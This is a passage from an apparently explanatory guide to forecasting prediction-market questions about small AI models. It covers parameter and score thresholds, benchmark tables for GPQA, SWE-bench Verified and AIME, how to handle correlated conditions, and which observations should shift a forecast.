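- In November 2026, the company PrismML compressed Qwen3.8-27B to 5.9 gigabytes, as HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* reported. K2-Horizon 7B takes up 18 gigabytes uncompressed. A trader could fairly say that the 27-billion-parameter model is now the smaller of the two. The rule on total parameters excludes it anyway.

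Other disputes would be about the score. Between the August and September tables, Gemini 3 Flash rose by 1.0 point on the ECI and Muse Spark fell by 2.0. A small model at 149 or 151 could similarly cross the threshold before the final table. This adds a small chance of a YES by luck, since a developer with several models slightly below the threshold needs only one of them to drift over it. The illustration adds one percentage point for this, which brings the probability of YES to 55%.

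A different index would have had the same problem. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August and 20 in November, evidently because the firm changed the tests or the scale. If a forecasting question had required "a score of 45", the change would have made that score almost impossible to reach.

### When a question has several conditions

Some questions require one model to pass several tests. Manifold's *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence (<10B param human-competitive STEM model before 2027)?* requires a model with under 10 billion parameters to score above 75% on GPQA, above 80% on SWE-bench Verified and above 95% on MATH. In July 2025, traders gave this a 25% chance. The 2030 version, described earlier, stood at 72% both then and in February 2026. The two July probabilities imply a 63% chance that a model would qualify in the three years after 2026 if none had done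 so before.

These are the best recent scores for models of this size, all from the *K2-Horizon* report. IFM doesn't give MATH scores, so the last column shows results on AIME 2026, a much harder mathematics contest.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (needs over 75%) | SWE-bench Verified (needs over 80%) | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 7B | 75.6% | 72.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.6% | 50.8% | 88.0% |
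| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 68.9% | 65.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.1% | 41.2% | 85.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 63.1% | 47.7% | 90.6% |

The MATH condition is almost certainly met. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH when it solved only 80% of an earlier AIME. Several small models have also passed 75% on GPQA. None has passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified. K2-Horizon 7B would have to solve 39 more of the 500 tasks to do so.

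SWE-bench Verified therefore determines the date, and an early trader could have foreseen this. When someone asked whether larger models already reached the three scores, the question's author replied that o1 had roughly reached those for GPQA and MATH but no model had yet reached the SWE-bench score. A forecaster with limited time should spend nearly all of it on the hardest condition.

#### Why the probabilities can't simply be multiplied

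A trader in July 2025 might have given a 60% chance to the GPQA condition, 30% to SWE-bench Verified and 80% to MATH. Multiplying these gives a 14% chance of meeting all three, which is right only if the results are independent. But better training data and better reasoning help with all three tests, so a small model that can repair real software will probably do well at science and mathematics too. If every model that met the SWE-bench Verified condition also met the other two, the chance of meeting all three would be 30%.

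The usual way to handle this is to take the hardest condition first and ask how likely the others are *given* that a model has met it:

$$P(\text{all three}) = P(\text{SWE}) \times P(\text{GPQA} \mid \text{SWE}) \times P(\text{MATH} \mid \text{SWE, GPQA})$$

Inputs of 30%, 85% and 98% give 25%, which happens to equal the market price. The inputs are invented, but they show how much the two calculations can differ.

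Across the eight models under 10 billion parameters in IFM's results, the correlation between scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond is about 0.77. The link looks weaker among the best models. K2-Horizon 7B leads Qwen3.5-9B by more than 20 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 5 on GPQA Diamond. Someone who tracked the best score on each test separately would think that small models had comfortably passed the GPQA threshold, but the only model close to the SWE-bench threshold has passed the GPQA one by about one question. In IFM's *K2 Horizon*, a version of the 7B with an add-on for faster writing scores 77.1% and 70.1% on the two tests. Small changes like this can push a model over one threshold and further from another.

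#### The time limit

The rules also allow only one minute per question. The author expected this to make little difference, since a model with 10 billion parameters on ideal hardware could write more than 100,000 tokens in that time. The limit may matter little for an exam, but repairing software involves running programs and tests, which take time however fast the model writes. IFM set no limit on the number of steps when it ran SWE-bench Verified, so a strict resolver could reject a score of 85%.

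The rules let a model search a fixed database and use any other supporting software that doesn't involve other AI systems. One trader who bet on YES argued that small models would learn to look up technical documentation instead of storing it, which would free their parameters for reasoning. The rules disqualify a model that has obviously memorised the answers.

The 2027 version closes in under four weeks, and no model qualifies. An illustrative probability is 2%, mainly to allow for an unexpected release. For the 2030 version, 85% seems reasonable. The best small model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 20 points between February and September 2026, and small models have three more years to gain the eight points still needed. Most of the remaining doubt is about the time limit and whether anyone will run the tests as the rules require. The 72% price predates K2-Horizon, so traders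 may well have raised it since.

### What should change the forecast?

A forecast is easier to update honestly if the forecaster decides in advance what would change it. The table uses the GPT-5 question again, which now has a 55% chance of resolving YES. In each row, nothing else has changed.

| Observation | New probability of YES |
|---|---|
| An independent tester gives a model under 10 billion parameters at least 85% on GPQA Diamond | 75% |
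| Epoch gives K2-Horizon 7B an ECI of 145 or more | 65% |
| Epoch starts scoring new models under 10 billion parameters routinely | 64% |
| Epoch gives Qwen3.8-27B an ECI of 152 or more | 60% |
| Alibaba releases another generation of open models with none under 10 billion parameters | 48% |
| Epoch gives Qwen3.8-27B an ECI below 147 | 45% |
| Epoch gives K2-Horizon 7B an ECI below 138 | 45% |
| No model has matched GPT-5 by the end of June 2027 | 40% |

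Two of these figures follow from the earlier calculations, and the other rows are judgements. If Epoch scored models routinely, the chance that a good enough model gets a qualifying score would rise from 80% to about 95%, and 95% of 67% is 64%. If June 2027 passes without a match, the combined curve gives a 48% chance of one in the next six months, which falls to about 40% after allowing for missing scores.

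The changes shouldn't be added together, because they may partly share a cause. For example, if Epoch scored both Qwen3.8-27B and K2-Horizon 7B higher than expected, a revision that favours models trained for coding might partly explain both scores.

Some news that sounds relevant should barely move the forecast. A new record by a frontier model doesn't make GPT-5 any harder to match, though the new model may be a better teacher for small ones. A model with 3 billion active parameters but 30 billion in total doesn't qualify, however good it is. A developer's announcement that its 9-billion-parameter model "rivals GPT-5" on a few chosen tests should raise the forecast by a percentage point or two at most until somebody else has tested the model.
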